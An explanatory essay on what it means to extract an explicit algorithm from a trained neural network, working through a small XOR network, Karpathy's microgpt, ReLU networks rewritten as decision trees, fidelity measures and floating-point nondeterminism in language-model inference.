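# Extracting an explicit algorithm from a trained neural network, and whether doing so changes how intelligent it seems

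## What a trained network contains and what extraction can mean

An artificial neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers until the calculation gives good answers on a set of examples. Such networks recognise faces, translate and write prose, but the people who build them usually cannot state the steps that led to a given answer. Extracting an algorithm from a network means writing down what it does as an explicit program. The phrase covers several different tasks, some trivial and some still open research problems. These tasks also have different implications for an old suspicion that a machine stops seeming intelligent as soon as someone can read its rules.

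### Units, weights and training

A network consists of units arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and one more number called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Neural Networks*). A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The architecture is the fixed plan that specifies the number of layers, the number of units in each, the connections between units, and the non-linear function. Training sets the weights, a term that includes the biases from here on. A forward pass is one run of the arithmetic from input to output.

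Here is a network small enough to work through on paper, with two inputs, x1 and x2, two units in the middle ("hidden" units, in the jargon), and one output:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2
```

It comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Besides the plan, the whole network is nine numbers: four weights of 1 between the inputs and the hidden units, biases of 0 and −1, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. (Multiplying by 1 and adding 0 leave no trace in the formulas.) The forward pass for every pair of binary inputs goes like this:

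| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is called exclusive or, or XOR. The network needs the max in its formulas to compute XOR. Without it, the network reduces to a single weighted sum plus a constant, and the sum with the lowest squared error on these four cases outputs 0.5 every time.

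These weights were chosen by hand. Training would have to find them from the four examples. It starts from small random weights, runs the forward pass, and measures the error, for instance as the average squared gap between the outputs and the right answers. Then it calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process. Suppose eight of the nine weights are already correct and the last is −1.5 instead of −2. The inputs (1, 1) then give 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 0, and the average squared error over the four cases is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. The slope of the error with respect to that weight is 0.25, so with a step size of one, training subtracts 0.25 from the weight, which takes it to −1.75 and the error to about 0.016. Real training moves all the weights at once, and the final weights depend on the starting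 ones. *Deep Feedforward Networks* warns that in practice training would usually not find clean whole numbers like these.

Training produces a list of numbers, the network's weights. Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and an architecture together fully specify a network's behaviour on every possible input. But the numbers have no labels, and many different lists give the same behaviour. For example, swapping the hidden units h1 and h2, along with the weights attached to them, changes the list but none of the outputs.

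### One network written three ways

Someone who wants the example network as a program has at least three options. One is to type the arithmetic into a programming language:

```
def network(x1, x2):
    h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
    h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
    return h1 - 2*h2
```

Another option is to keep only the inputs and outputs, as a table with four rows: (0, 0) gives 0, (0, 1) gives 1, (1, 0) gives 1, and (1, 1) gives 0. A further option is to write the one-line rule "return 1 if exactly one input is 1, otherwise 0".

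The code, the table and the rule give the same answers on binary inputs, but they differ on the pair (0.5, 0.5). The network's units compute h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so it outputs 1. The code does the same arithmetic and also returns 1. The table has no row for this pair, and the rule returns 0 because neither input is 1.

For the inputs (2, 0), the network computes h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0, and so does the code. The table again has no row for these inputs. The rule also returns 0, but only because of how it is worded. A programmer could just as well have written "return 1 if the inputs differ", which gives the same results on all four binary cases but returns 1 for (2, 0). At (2, 1) the network outputs −1, which neither the table nor any wording of the rule can produce.

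### Kinds of extraction

The typed-out arithmetic is an exact copy of the network, written as ordinary code that performs the same operations with the same weights. Anyone can make such a copy of any network if they have its weights and architecture. (A network of this kind can also be rewritten as a set of if-then cases, which the next section covers.) A copy with nine weights is easy to read, but one with billions is as hard to read as the original network, because the difficulty is in understanding the weights, which the copy leaves unchanged.

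The four-row table is a lookup table, a program that only stores an answer for every input and retrieves it. It explains nothing, and it doubles in size with each additional binary input. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 binary inputs, so its table would need about 10^236 rows.

The one-line rule is a readable program, meaning one short and structured enough for a person to explain and predict what it does. It may also be a stand-in program, depending on where it came from. If someone arrived at the rule by looking at the network's four answers, it fits those answers but isn't meant to describe how the network produces them. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, is the model example of this approach. Their algorithm, Trepan, queries a trained network and uses the responses to grow a decision tree, a branching series of questions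 that ends in an answer. The tree approximates what the network computes, but it can't show whether the network does anything resembling a series of questions, because it is fitted only to the network's answers.

Decompilation is the harder job of deriving a readable program from the weights, so that its parts correspond to parts of the network's computation. For the example it might come out like this:

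```
ones = x1 + x2                  # does the job of h1
both = 1 if ones == 2 else 0    # does the job of h2
return ones - 2*both
```

In words, the program counts the ones and subtracts two if both inputs are 1. This is clumsier than "exactly one input is 1", but someone can test whether it matches the network's internal steps by interfering with them. Forcing h2 to zero changes the network's output for (1, 1) to 2, and forcing `both` to zero does the same to the program's output. The one-line rule has no corresponding part to set to zero. The decompiled version also gives the network's answers on the two stray inputs, 1 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0 for (2, 0), because it kept the network's addition. It still fails at (2, 1), where it returns 3 and the network returns −1.

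The word "decompilation" comes from ordinary software, where a compiler turns a programmer's source code into machine code and a decompiler tries to reconstruct the source. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* points out that the comparison does not fully hold for a trained network, whose source "never existed as text at all". A decompiler for networks therefore has no original to recover, and nobody can check its output against one.

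For real networks, it is hard to extract a program that is both exact and readable. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It proves that, given a simplifying assumption about one rescaling step, a transformer of the type studied can be translated exactly into a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. But the size of the translation grows exponentially with the number of layers. Making it readable requires cutting most of it, and the shortened program is no longer guaranteed to match the network.

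### Measuring fidelity

So any extracted program that is not an exact copy needs a measure of how closely it follows the network, called fidelity. A faithful program repeats the network's mistakes, so fidelity is different from accuracy, which measures correct answers on the task. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* sets out a list of criteria from 1995 in which Andrews and colleagues separated the two.

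The strictest standard is that the extracted program gives the same output as the network on every input. An exact copy of the network meets this standard by construction. Showing that any other program meets it requires a proof or a check of every input. Such a check is feasible for four inputs but not for 10^236.

Researchers mostly report match accuracy, the share of tested inputs on which the extracted program gives the same answer as the network. Huang and colleagues use a strict version of this measure. Their models predict a symbol at many positions in a sequence, and they count a sequence as a match only if the program's top prediction agrees with the model's at every position scored in training. They accept a decompiled program as faithful when at least 90% of inputs match.

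A threshold like that depends heavily on which inputs went into the test. Take the wrong rule "return 1 if at least one input is 1" as a candidate for the example network. It agrees with the network on three of the four binary inputs and fails on (1, 1). Tested on all four equally, it gets 75%. Tested on a sample in which (1, 1) turns up five times in a hundred, it gets 95% and passes, although it has missed the only case that distinguishes exclusive or from plain or. (Huang and colleagues have some protection against this, since they carve their programs out of the network itself instead of fitting them to its answers.)

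Agreement on inputs unlike the tested ones is therefore worth measuring separately, and it is often much lower. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook provides a small, unintended example. It reproduces the XOR network from Goodfellow and colleagues but adds a ReLU to the output unit. The two versions agree on all four binary inputs, so match accuracy on those inputs would be 100%. It would not reveal that whenever the inputs sum to more than 2, the original outputs a negative number and the other version outputs 0.

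### Function, algorithm and program

Even perfect fidelity concerns only what a network computes, while "extracting the algorithm" suggests also recovering the steps the network uses to compute it. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, separates three levels. A function is what gets computed, such as sorting a list. An algorithm is a way of computing a function. Mergesort (split the list, sort the halves, merge them) and quicksort (divide the list around a chosen element, then sort each side) are two algorithms for sorting. A program is the steps written out in some language, so students who each code mergesort can write different programs for the same algorithm.

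The example network makes the gap between function and algorithm easy to see. Keep the architecture and change the weights:

```
g1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
g2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
y  = g1 + g2
```

This network also outputs 1 exactly when one of two binary inputs is 1 and the other is 0, but it measures how far apart the inputs are instead of counting. On the four binary cases, it computes the same function as the earlier network with a different algorithm. Their outputs differ at (0.5, 0.5), where this network outputs 0, and at (2, 0), where it outputs 2. Training could produce either algorithm.

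Trained networks can also compute the same function using different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learn modular addition, the kind in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Even with the same training examples, small changes to the training settings or the random starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms, and sometimes to several running in parallel inside one network. We therefore can't identify a network's algorithm just by knowing the function it computes.

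Looking inside a network may not settle which algorithm it runs, either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively for explanations. They found 85 circuits, here meaning sub-networks that still compute XOR without error when the rest of the network is removed. For each circuit, they counted the ways to read its units as logic gates consistently with the units' actual values. They found about 536 on average, or some 45,500 explanations in all. In a wider set of small networks, none had exactly one such reading. The total somewhat overstates the variety of algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. They also found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several functions at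 once, and they leave open how far the result carries over to large models. Still, the result is a reason to use the phrase "the algorithm inside the network" with care, because a decompiler that passes its tests has found one algorithm that fits, and others may fit equally well.

It is also hard to say when two programs use the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise criterion captures the intuitive idea. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, such as 21 and 6. One version divides and keeps the remainder. Dividing 21 by 6 leaves 3, and dividing 6 by 3 leaves 0, so the answer is 3. Another version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal: 21 becomes 15, then 9, then 3, and then 6 becomes 3. People can reasonably disagree about whether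 these are one algorithm or two. On a very simple machine that writes numbers as strings of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. Yanofsky, who does propose a definition, concedes that whether two programs are essentially the same is "really a subjective decision". So the claim that an extracted program works the same way as the network is always a claim at some chosen level of detail. The three-line program above matches the example network at the level of h1 and h2, but not at the level of individual multiplications.

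### Seeming intelligent and being intelligent

A system seems intelligent to an observer when she is inclined, given what she knows about it, to credit it with intelligence. Whether it is intelligent depends on the system itself, whatever anyone thinks of it. Something the observer reads can therefore change how intelligent the system seems to her without changing the system.

Whether extraction makes a network seem less intelligent therefore depends on the kind of extraction. An exact copy gives the same output as the network on every input, so a person who judges by outputs has no reason to rate the two differently. For a large network, the copy is also no easier to read than the weights, so she has not learned the rules in any useful sense. A stand-in program is a different system that agrees with the network on some range of inputs. If a short decision tree reproduces nearly all of a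 network's answers, that is decent evidence that those questions had an easy solution, but weak evidence about how the network solved them.

The old suspicion that a system seems less intelligent once it is explained applies most strongly to decompilation. Writing the readable program doesn't change the network's weights, so the network keeps whatever intelligence it had. But a reader who now knows the steps may find them disappointing merely because she can follow them. Or she may discover that the network relied on a crude shortcut, in which case her lower opinion corrects an earlier overestimate.

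## Copying a network exactly into ordinary code

Typing out the nine-weight XOR network took four lines of code. Copying a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works the same way but has more details to track. The model's weights stop changing when training stops, so a file can hold everything it has learned. But the weights alone aren't enough to reproduce what it writes, and people disagree about whether even a complete copy counts as an extracted algorithm.

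### What a complete record contains

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a 200-line Python program that trains a small transformer on about 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan". The model works one letter at a time. It takes the letters so far and outputs a probability for each possible next letter. It has 4,192 weights where large commercial models have hundreds of billions, but Karpathy argues that the core procedure is the same and that the rest is engineering. Reproducing its output exactly takes six things:

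| Part of the record | In microgpt | What goes missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4,192 numbers | Everything the model learned |
| Architecture | one layer, four attention heads, ReLU units | Which number multiplies what |
| Tokeniser | a numbering of 26 letters, plus a marker for the start and end of a name | The link between numbers and text |
| Sampling rule | a random draw at "temperature" 0.5 | The step from probabilities to one chosen letter |
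| Random seed | 42 | The ability to get the same names again |
| Text so far | the earlier letters of the name | All context except the current letter and its position |

Without the trained weights, the code still runs, but it guesses. Before training, the model gives the correct next letter a probability of about 1 in 27, which is chance. After a thousand training steps the typical figure is about 1 in 11. (That is still poor, but nobody can predict the next letter of a name very well.)

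A network's architecture can't be fully worked out from its weights. The attention step in microgpt, described below, uses four square grids of 256 numbers each. The grids would have the same shape if the model had two or eight attention heads instead of four, but its outputs would be different. The weights also don't show whether the units apply ReLU or some other function.

The tokeniser turns text into whole numbers and back. The numbering is arbitrary, and Karpathy remarks that the symbols might as well be emoji. Decoding the output with the wrong numbering would produce names in a substitution cipher. A patient person could crack this cipher for 26 letters, but it would be much harder with commercial tokenisers, which number around 100,000 word fragments.

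The network's arithmetic produces only probabilities, so the program needs a sampling rule to pick each letter. The program divides the model's scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. For three letters, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The same weights therefore produce more typical names at a low temperature and stranger ones at a high temperature.

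The seed is the starting value for the program's random numbers, and a program that always picks the most probable letter doesn't need one. Karpathy's script sets the seed once, at the top, then uses the same stream of random numbers to shuffle the names, fill in the starting weights and, after training, pick the letters. Someone who saved only the finished weights and restarted the stream with seed 42 would therefore not get "kamon" as the first name. They would need the state of the random number generator when sampling began, or have to rerun the whole script.

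A chatbot's reply depends on more than the messages a user can see. The model continues a single sequence made up of the operator's instructions, the user's message and the reply so far. The same weights will produce different replies if they are run on a record that omits the operator's hidden instructions.

With all six parts in place, the copy gives the same output every time, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

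### The forward pass as a program

Here is microgpt's forward pass with the details folded into helper functions:

```
def score_next(letter, position, earlier):
    x = rescale(letter_table[letter] + position_table[position])
    x = x + attention(rescale(x), earlier)
    x = x + W2 * relu(W1 * rescale(x))
    return W_out * x
```

Throughout, `x` is a list of 16 numbers. `W1`, `W2` and `W_out` are grids of weights. Multiplying a grid by a list produces a new list, where each entry is a weighted sum of the entries in the old list.

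Suppose the model has processed the name "emma" as far as the second m and has to score what could come next. The program first looks up two rows of weights, one for the letter m and one for position 3 (the start marker is at position 0). It adds the rows entry by entry, then rescales the result so that the average of the squared entries is 1. For example, this rescaling turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13).

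Attention comes next, and it is the only step in which earlier letters affect the current one. Three grids of weights turn the 16 numbers into three new lists, called the query, key and value. The program adds the new key and value to those it stored for earlier positions. It cuts each list into four pieces of four numbers, one for each attention head, and the heads work separately. A head multiplies its query by each stored key, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by 2, the square root of the piece's length. This gives one score per position. Suppose the scores are 0 for the start marker, 2 for the letter e and 0 for each m. The program raises Euler's number (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, an operation called softmax. The letter e gets a share of 71%, and the other three positions get just under 10% each. The head's output is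 the average of the four stored values, weighted by these shares. Another grid of weights mixes the outputs of the four heads, and the program adds the result to `x`.

Karpathy suggests that at this point in "emma" the query might amount to a search for recent vowels, which the key of the e would match. He gives this as an example of what training could produce. The code contains only products and sums, and no label marks any head as a vowel finder.

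After attention, `W1` expands the 16 numbers to 64 units, each unit applies ReLU, and `W2` reduces the 64 results to 16, which the program adds to `x` again. `W_out` then turns the 16 numbers into 27 scores, one for each letter and one for the marker that ends the name. Softmax, with the temperature, turns the scores into probabilities, which the program uses to draw a letter or the end marker at random. If it draws `a`, it runs again with `a` at position 4. It stops when it draws the end marker or the name fills all 16 positions.

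Scoring one letter takes 3,504 multiplications by a weight, plus the smaller sums inside attention. At ten seconds each, a person could do the multiplications by hand in about ten hours.

### How much of the program is data

The forward pass in microgpt takes fewer than 50 lines of code, and the model's weights would fill about 17 kilobytes at four bytes each, so the code and weights are not very different in size. As models grow, the weights quickly become much larger than the code. Karpathy's earlier *llama2.c* (2023) runs models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, using a single C file of about 970 lines. At an estimated 40 characters a line, that file is about 39,000 bytes, while the weight file Karpathy published for one small story-writing model is 60,816,028 bytes, more than 99.9% of the total. The same C file also runs a sibling model with a 438-megabyte weight file.

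Nicholas Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* (2023) presents a program of about 3,000 bytes that runs GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The largest version has about 1.6 billion weights, which take up 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, or about two million bytes of data for every byte of code.

### Turning the weights into if-then cases

An exact copy can have its weights written into its formulas instead of kept in a separate list. A ReLU unit is a small if-then statement. Once you know which units are on (positive) and which are off, the whole network reduces to one linear formula.

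In the example network the inputs enter only through their sum, s = x1 + x2, so h1 = max(0, s), h2 = max(0, s − 1) and the output is h1 − 2·h2. Two units have four on-off patterns:

- With both units off, s is at most 0 and the output is 0.
- With h1 on and h2 off, s lies between 0 and 1 and the output is s.
- With both on, s is above 1 and the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s.
- With h1 off and h2 on, s would have to be at most 0 and also above 1, which is impossible.

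So the network is equivalent to this program:

```
def network(x1, x2):
    s = x1 + x2
    if s <= 0: return 0
    if s <= 1: return s
    return 2 - s
```

The program agrees with the network on every pair of numbers, including (2, 1), where the one-line XOR rule failed. The nine weights no longer appear as a list, because the algebra has combined them into the thresholds and formulas. The program is also easy to read. The output rises from 0 to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, then falls at the same rate, so its graph looks like a tent.

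The same procedure works for deeper networks of this kind. For two hidden layers, and leaving out the biases, the output is

y = W3 · D2 · W2 · D1 · W1 · x

where the W's are the grids of weights and each D is a grid with a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For a fixed pattern, the product of all five grids is a single grid, which is to say a single linear formula. To arrange the cases as a decision tree, one tests the first unit's condition, then the second unit's, and so on through the layers. A condition in a later layer takes a different form on each branch, because it depends on which earlier units are on.

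Nguyen and colleagues gave an algorithm for this conversion in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020). The best-known statement of the equivalence is in Aytekin's *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022), which claims it for any network with any activation function, the non-linear function the units apply. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves it for feedforward ReLU networks, in which information runs only from input to output. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues criticize earlier work for leaving gaps, such as omitting biases from the derivation. Without the −1 bias in h2, the example network outputs −1 for (0, 1) and no longer computes XOR.

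The claim about "any activation function" holds for smooth functions only if the tree can have infinitely many branches, as Aytekin acknowledges, because a smooth curve has no straight pieces. Monke and colleagues approximate such functions with straight segments, which makes the copy inexact. This limitation affects language models such as microgpt. Its 64 ReLU units fit the scheme, but softmax and the rescaling step are curved, so the finite tree doesn't extend to the whole model.

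### How many cases there are

A ReLU network with n units has at most 2 to the power n on-off patterns, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives this as an upper limit on its number of linear pieces. For 64 units the limit is 18,446,744,073,709,551,616. A computer listing a billion cases per second would need about 585 years to list them all. Aytekin uses the same figure to show that a first layer of 64 units alone makes the full tree unmanageable.

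But most of these patterns may never occur. In a single layer of 64 units reading two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and the pattern stays the same within each region between the lines. The first line cuts the plane in two. The second adds at most two regions, the third at most three, and so on. So 64 lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 2,081 regions, and every other pattern is a contradiction like the fourth case above. In the example network, the switching lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1 are parallel, so they make three regions rather than four.

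Montúfar and colleagues give the general formula for one layer, which they trace to a 1975 result by Zaslavsky. With d inputs and n units, the maximum number of regions is the number of ways to choose at most d of the n units. For 16 inputs and 64 units, the dimensions of the block in microgpt, the maximum is about 713 trillion. That is about 26,000 times smaller than the limit of 2^64, but still far too many to read. Aytekin also reports on a small network trained to compute y = x². Its tree starts with 16 cases and shrinks to five after he removes the contradictory ones.

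Extra layers increase the number of straight pieces further. In the example network, the output forms a tent as s runs from 0 to 2. If that output is doubled and fed into another copy of the network as its s, the copy's input rises from 0 to 2 and falls back to 0, so its output forms two tents. Every further copy doubles the number of tents. Ten copies in a row use 20 units and divide the range from 0 to 2 into 1,024 straight pieces, while a single layer of 20 units reading the same s could make at most 21. Montúfar and colleagues describe a layer as folding the space of inputs over on itself, so that whatever later layers compute applies to all the folded parts at once.

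A network reaches these maximums only with suitable weights. Montúfar and colleagues note that randomly chosen weights have some chance of reaching any achievable count, but that the chance may be very small. Hanin and Rolnick therefore bounded the average number of regions over possible weights instead of the maximum, in 2019 work described in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). The upper limit alone gives little indication of how large the pruned tree would be for a particular trained network.

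### Whether an exact copy counts as extraction

Some people think a trained network is already an explicit program, so there is nothing to extract, and rewriting it in C or as if-then cases only changes the notation. In *Demystifying artificial intelligence*, John D. Cook gives the example of a one-line program that prints 24*7. The number 168 appears nowhere in the code, but the computer still did what its programmer told it to do, indirectly. Cook regards artificial intelligence as software with much more of this indirection. Karpathy makes a similar argument when he discusses whether his model understands anything. He leaves the philosophical question to the reader, but says that "no magic is happening" and that the 200 lines of code contain the entire mechanism.

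But someone can have every line of the program and still not know what they wanted to know. Karpathy says that his model "doesn't learn explicit rules". It learns probabilities that reflect regularities in names, such as the tendency of q and u to appear together. No line of the code mentions q and u. If someone retrained the model on city names, every line of the forward pass would stay the same and only the data would differ. At the top of the source code, Karpathy calls it "the complete algorithm", which is fair as a description of how to train and run a model of this kind. But whatever method the model has for making up names is in the 4,192 numbers, not in the code. A person who spent ten hours on the arithmetic would know how likely each next letter was without knowing why.

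The if-then version seems to answer this complaint, because it moves the learned part out of the data and into the logic of the program. Aytekin presents it as progress on the black-box problem, which is reasonable for his five-case tree and for the three-case XOR program. Larger trees are harder to understand, both because they are longer and because each question compares a weighted sum of many inputs with a threshold. For an image of 784 pixels, a single question can involve 784 coefficients. Monke and colleagues build such trees exactly and more efficiently than earlier methods, but they describe the trees as possibly too complex to understand and still expect problems of scale with images.

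A tree can even be harder to follow than the network it came from. The ten-layer folding network has a short explanation: make a tent, double it, and repeat. Its tree has more than a thousand separate cases and doesn't show the repetition that explains them. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* (2020) that M units can represent a decision tree with 2 to the power M leaves because the branches share their weights, so writing out the tree replaces a compact description with a much longer one.

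Still, the equivalence gives some insight into single answers. Each input follows one path through the tree, which ends in a linear formula. In the example network, the formula at s = 0.7 is s, so raising either input raises the output. At s = 1.3 the formula is 2 − s, so raising either input lowers the output. Monke and colleagues use these formulas to calculate how much each input contributed to an answer. They compared the results with those of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate contributions from a network's responses to altered inputs. In test cases where the right explanation was known beforehand, only the calculation from the tree matched it. They concede that "importance" has more than one reasonable definition, which could bias such a comparison toward the definition the testers prefer. The formula describes what the network does near one input, and a different formula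 may apply a short distance away.

In *Reading Made-Up Minds*, Steele takes up an old objection to neural networks, that their knowledge sits in a mass of meaningless numbers. He finds versions of it in Minsky and Papert's 1988 epilogue to *Perceptrons* and in Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices". Steele replies that the raw bytes of a compiled program look just as meaningless, and nobody concludes that software is beyond understanding. He grants that no one can write a network's weights by hand, but he thinks people have slid from "can't author" to "can't understand", which is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

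That is a good argument against despair, but it doesn't show that an exact copy is an explanation. A company that ships only the compiled version of its software hands over the whole program but keeps the source code, and programmers consider having one very different from having the other. An exact copy of a network is like the compiled version. It is complete, as the people who call it an explicit program say, but their opponents are right that nobody has understood it yet.

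The owner of the copy can also run it on any input, alter any number in it and see which outputs change. Steele compares altering a network this way, without retraining it, to patching compiled software without its source code. Decompilation starts with the same kind of access, which people don't have if they can only query a model from outside.

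## How far the copied program is independent of hardware

An exact copy of microgpt makes up the same names on any computer, apart from small rounding differences. It is tempting to conclude that hardware has no bearing on what a network has learned. Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a network has learned is a finite list of numbers.
2. Any general-purpose computer can do the network's arithmetic on that list, given enough time and memory.
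3. So nothing about the learned behaviour depends on the machine that trained the network.

For the networks behind today's chatbots, the copied program is almost entirely independent of hardware. But rounding complicates the claim about arithmetic, and in some physical learning systems no list of settings captures everything the system has learned.

### The same computation on different machines

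Philosophers call something multiply realisable if physically different systems can have it or do it. Addition is an example, since an abacus, a pocket calculator and a person with a pencil can all add. The term mostly comes up in debates about minds, but the argument above also depends on a network's computation being multiply realisable.

Two systems can perform the same computation and still differ enormously in speed, energy use and memory. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights and needs roughly one multiplication per weight for every token, or word fragment, it produces. A person working by hand at ten seconds per multiplication would need about 2,500 years to produce one token. At two bytes each, the weights fill 16 gigabytes, and printing them at 500 to the page would take 16 million pages. The person would be computing the same function as a data centre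 running the model, but too slowly for anyone to hold a conversation with it. So the argument is at most about which outputs follow from which inputs.

### Why the same sum can have two answers

Ordinary arithmetic gives the same total whatever the order of addition. Computer arithmetic doesn't always do so:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3   gives   0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)   gives   0.6
```

Computers usually store such numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest after every step. The digits are binary, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. Because of the rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant decimal digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and the same happens when another 4 is added. But adding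 the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

A network's forward pass consists largely of long sums. Microgpt's code adds the numbers one at a time in a fixed order, so it mostly avoids variation caused by the order of addition. Commercial services use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. To add up a long list, a GPU may split it into parts, total each part and combine the subtotals. Splitting the list differently changes the order of addition, which sometimes changes the last digit of the result.

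A chatbot can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes this to the way servers process many users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects how the GPU splits its sums, so the answer can change with how busy the server is, which the user can't control. The article disputes the common explanation that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating the same large multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times gives results identical to the last digit.

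Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts diverged further.

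Rewriting the GPU routines so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size made all 1,000 texts identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, have since built on the method.

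That fixes the order on one type of chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on three types of Nvidia GPU, always picking the most probable token. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. (They also found a false alarm. One model's hidden instructions included the date, so test runs that continued past midnight seemed to show a hardware effect.)

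The differences aren't always as harmless as in the Feynman example. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the weights the same but varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 set-ups.

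Rounding changes the chosen token when it shifts the scores by more than the gap between the two leading candidates. Cooper and colleagues measured these gaps at 2.6 million positions. At a typical position the leading token was at least 50 times as probable as the runner-up, so rounding could not change the choice. But at about 1% of positions the leader was at most about 10% more probable. Ten times more precision makes changes about ten times rarer, but only exact arithmetic rules them out.

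So they fixed the order of addition instead. Their routines add numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the grids being multiplied, and use only operations whose rounding follows IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. The multiplications by weights then matched to the last bit on all three GPUs. The text was identical across GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem because two candidates for a single token were nearly tied, but the final answer stayed the same. They traced the difference to the attention step, where they had not fixed the order of addition.

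Any computer can therefore do the arithmetic, as long as "the arithmetic" includes the order of the additions and the rule for rounding each one. A complete record of a network should include those details along with the weights and the architecture. Cooper and colleagues describe a program called Hawkeye that imitates the undocumented rounding of Nvidia's matrix hardware on an ordinary processor, although it runs about ten times slower. The machine that trained the network has no special standing, because the weights and formulas define a function on exact numbers, which every machine approximates.

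Rounding can also affect the weights that training produces. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, and often one program generates the answers while another adjusts the weights. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, rounding differences between two such programs made training collapse partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs' results matched to the last bit, or when a correction term accounted for the mismatch.

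### Storing the weights with fewer digits

Engineers often round the weights themselves to save memory and energy. This is a bigger change than reordering a sum, because it produces a different list of weights.

Suppose a unit has the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.58, and the number format allows only multiples of 0.25. The weights become 0.25, 0 and 0.5. If all three inputs are 1, the unit's total changes only from 0.77 to 0.75, because the rounding errors nearly cancel. With inputs of 1, −1 and 1, the errors add up, and the total drops from 1.01 to 0.75. A rounded network is therefore close to the original on many inputs and noticeably off on some. It is no longer an exact copy, so match accuracy is the way to judge it, as with any other approximation.

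The gaps that Cooper and colleagues measured indicate roughly what such a copy preserves. Suppose rounding the weights shifts the relative probability of the two leading tokens by about 10%. Only the closest 1% of choices could change, and half of those shifts favour the token that was already ahead, so about one choice in 200 flips. At that rate, half of all answers would differ from the original's within about 140 tokens, even though the rounded network agrees with the original on nearly every choice.

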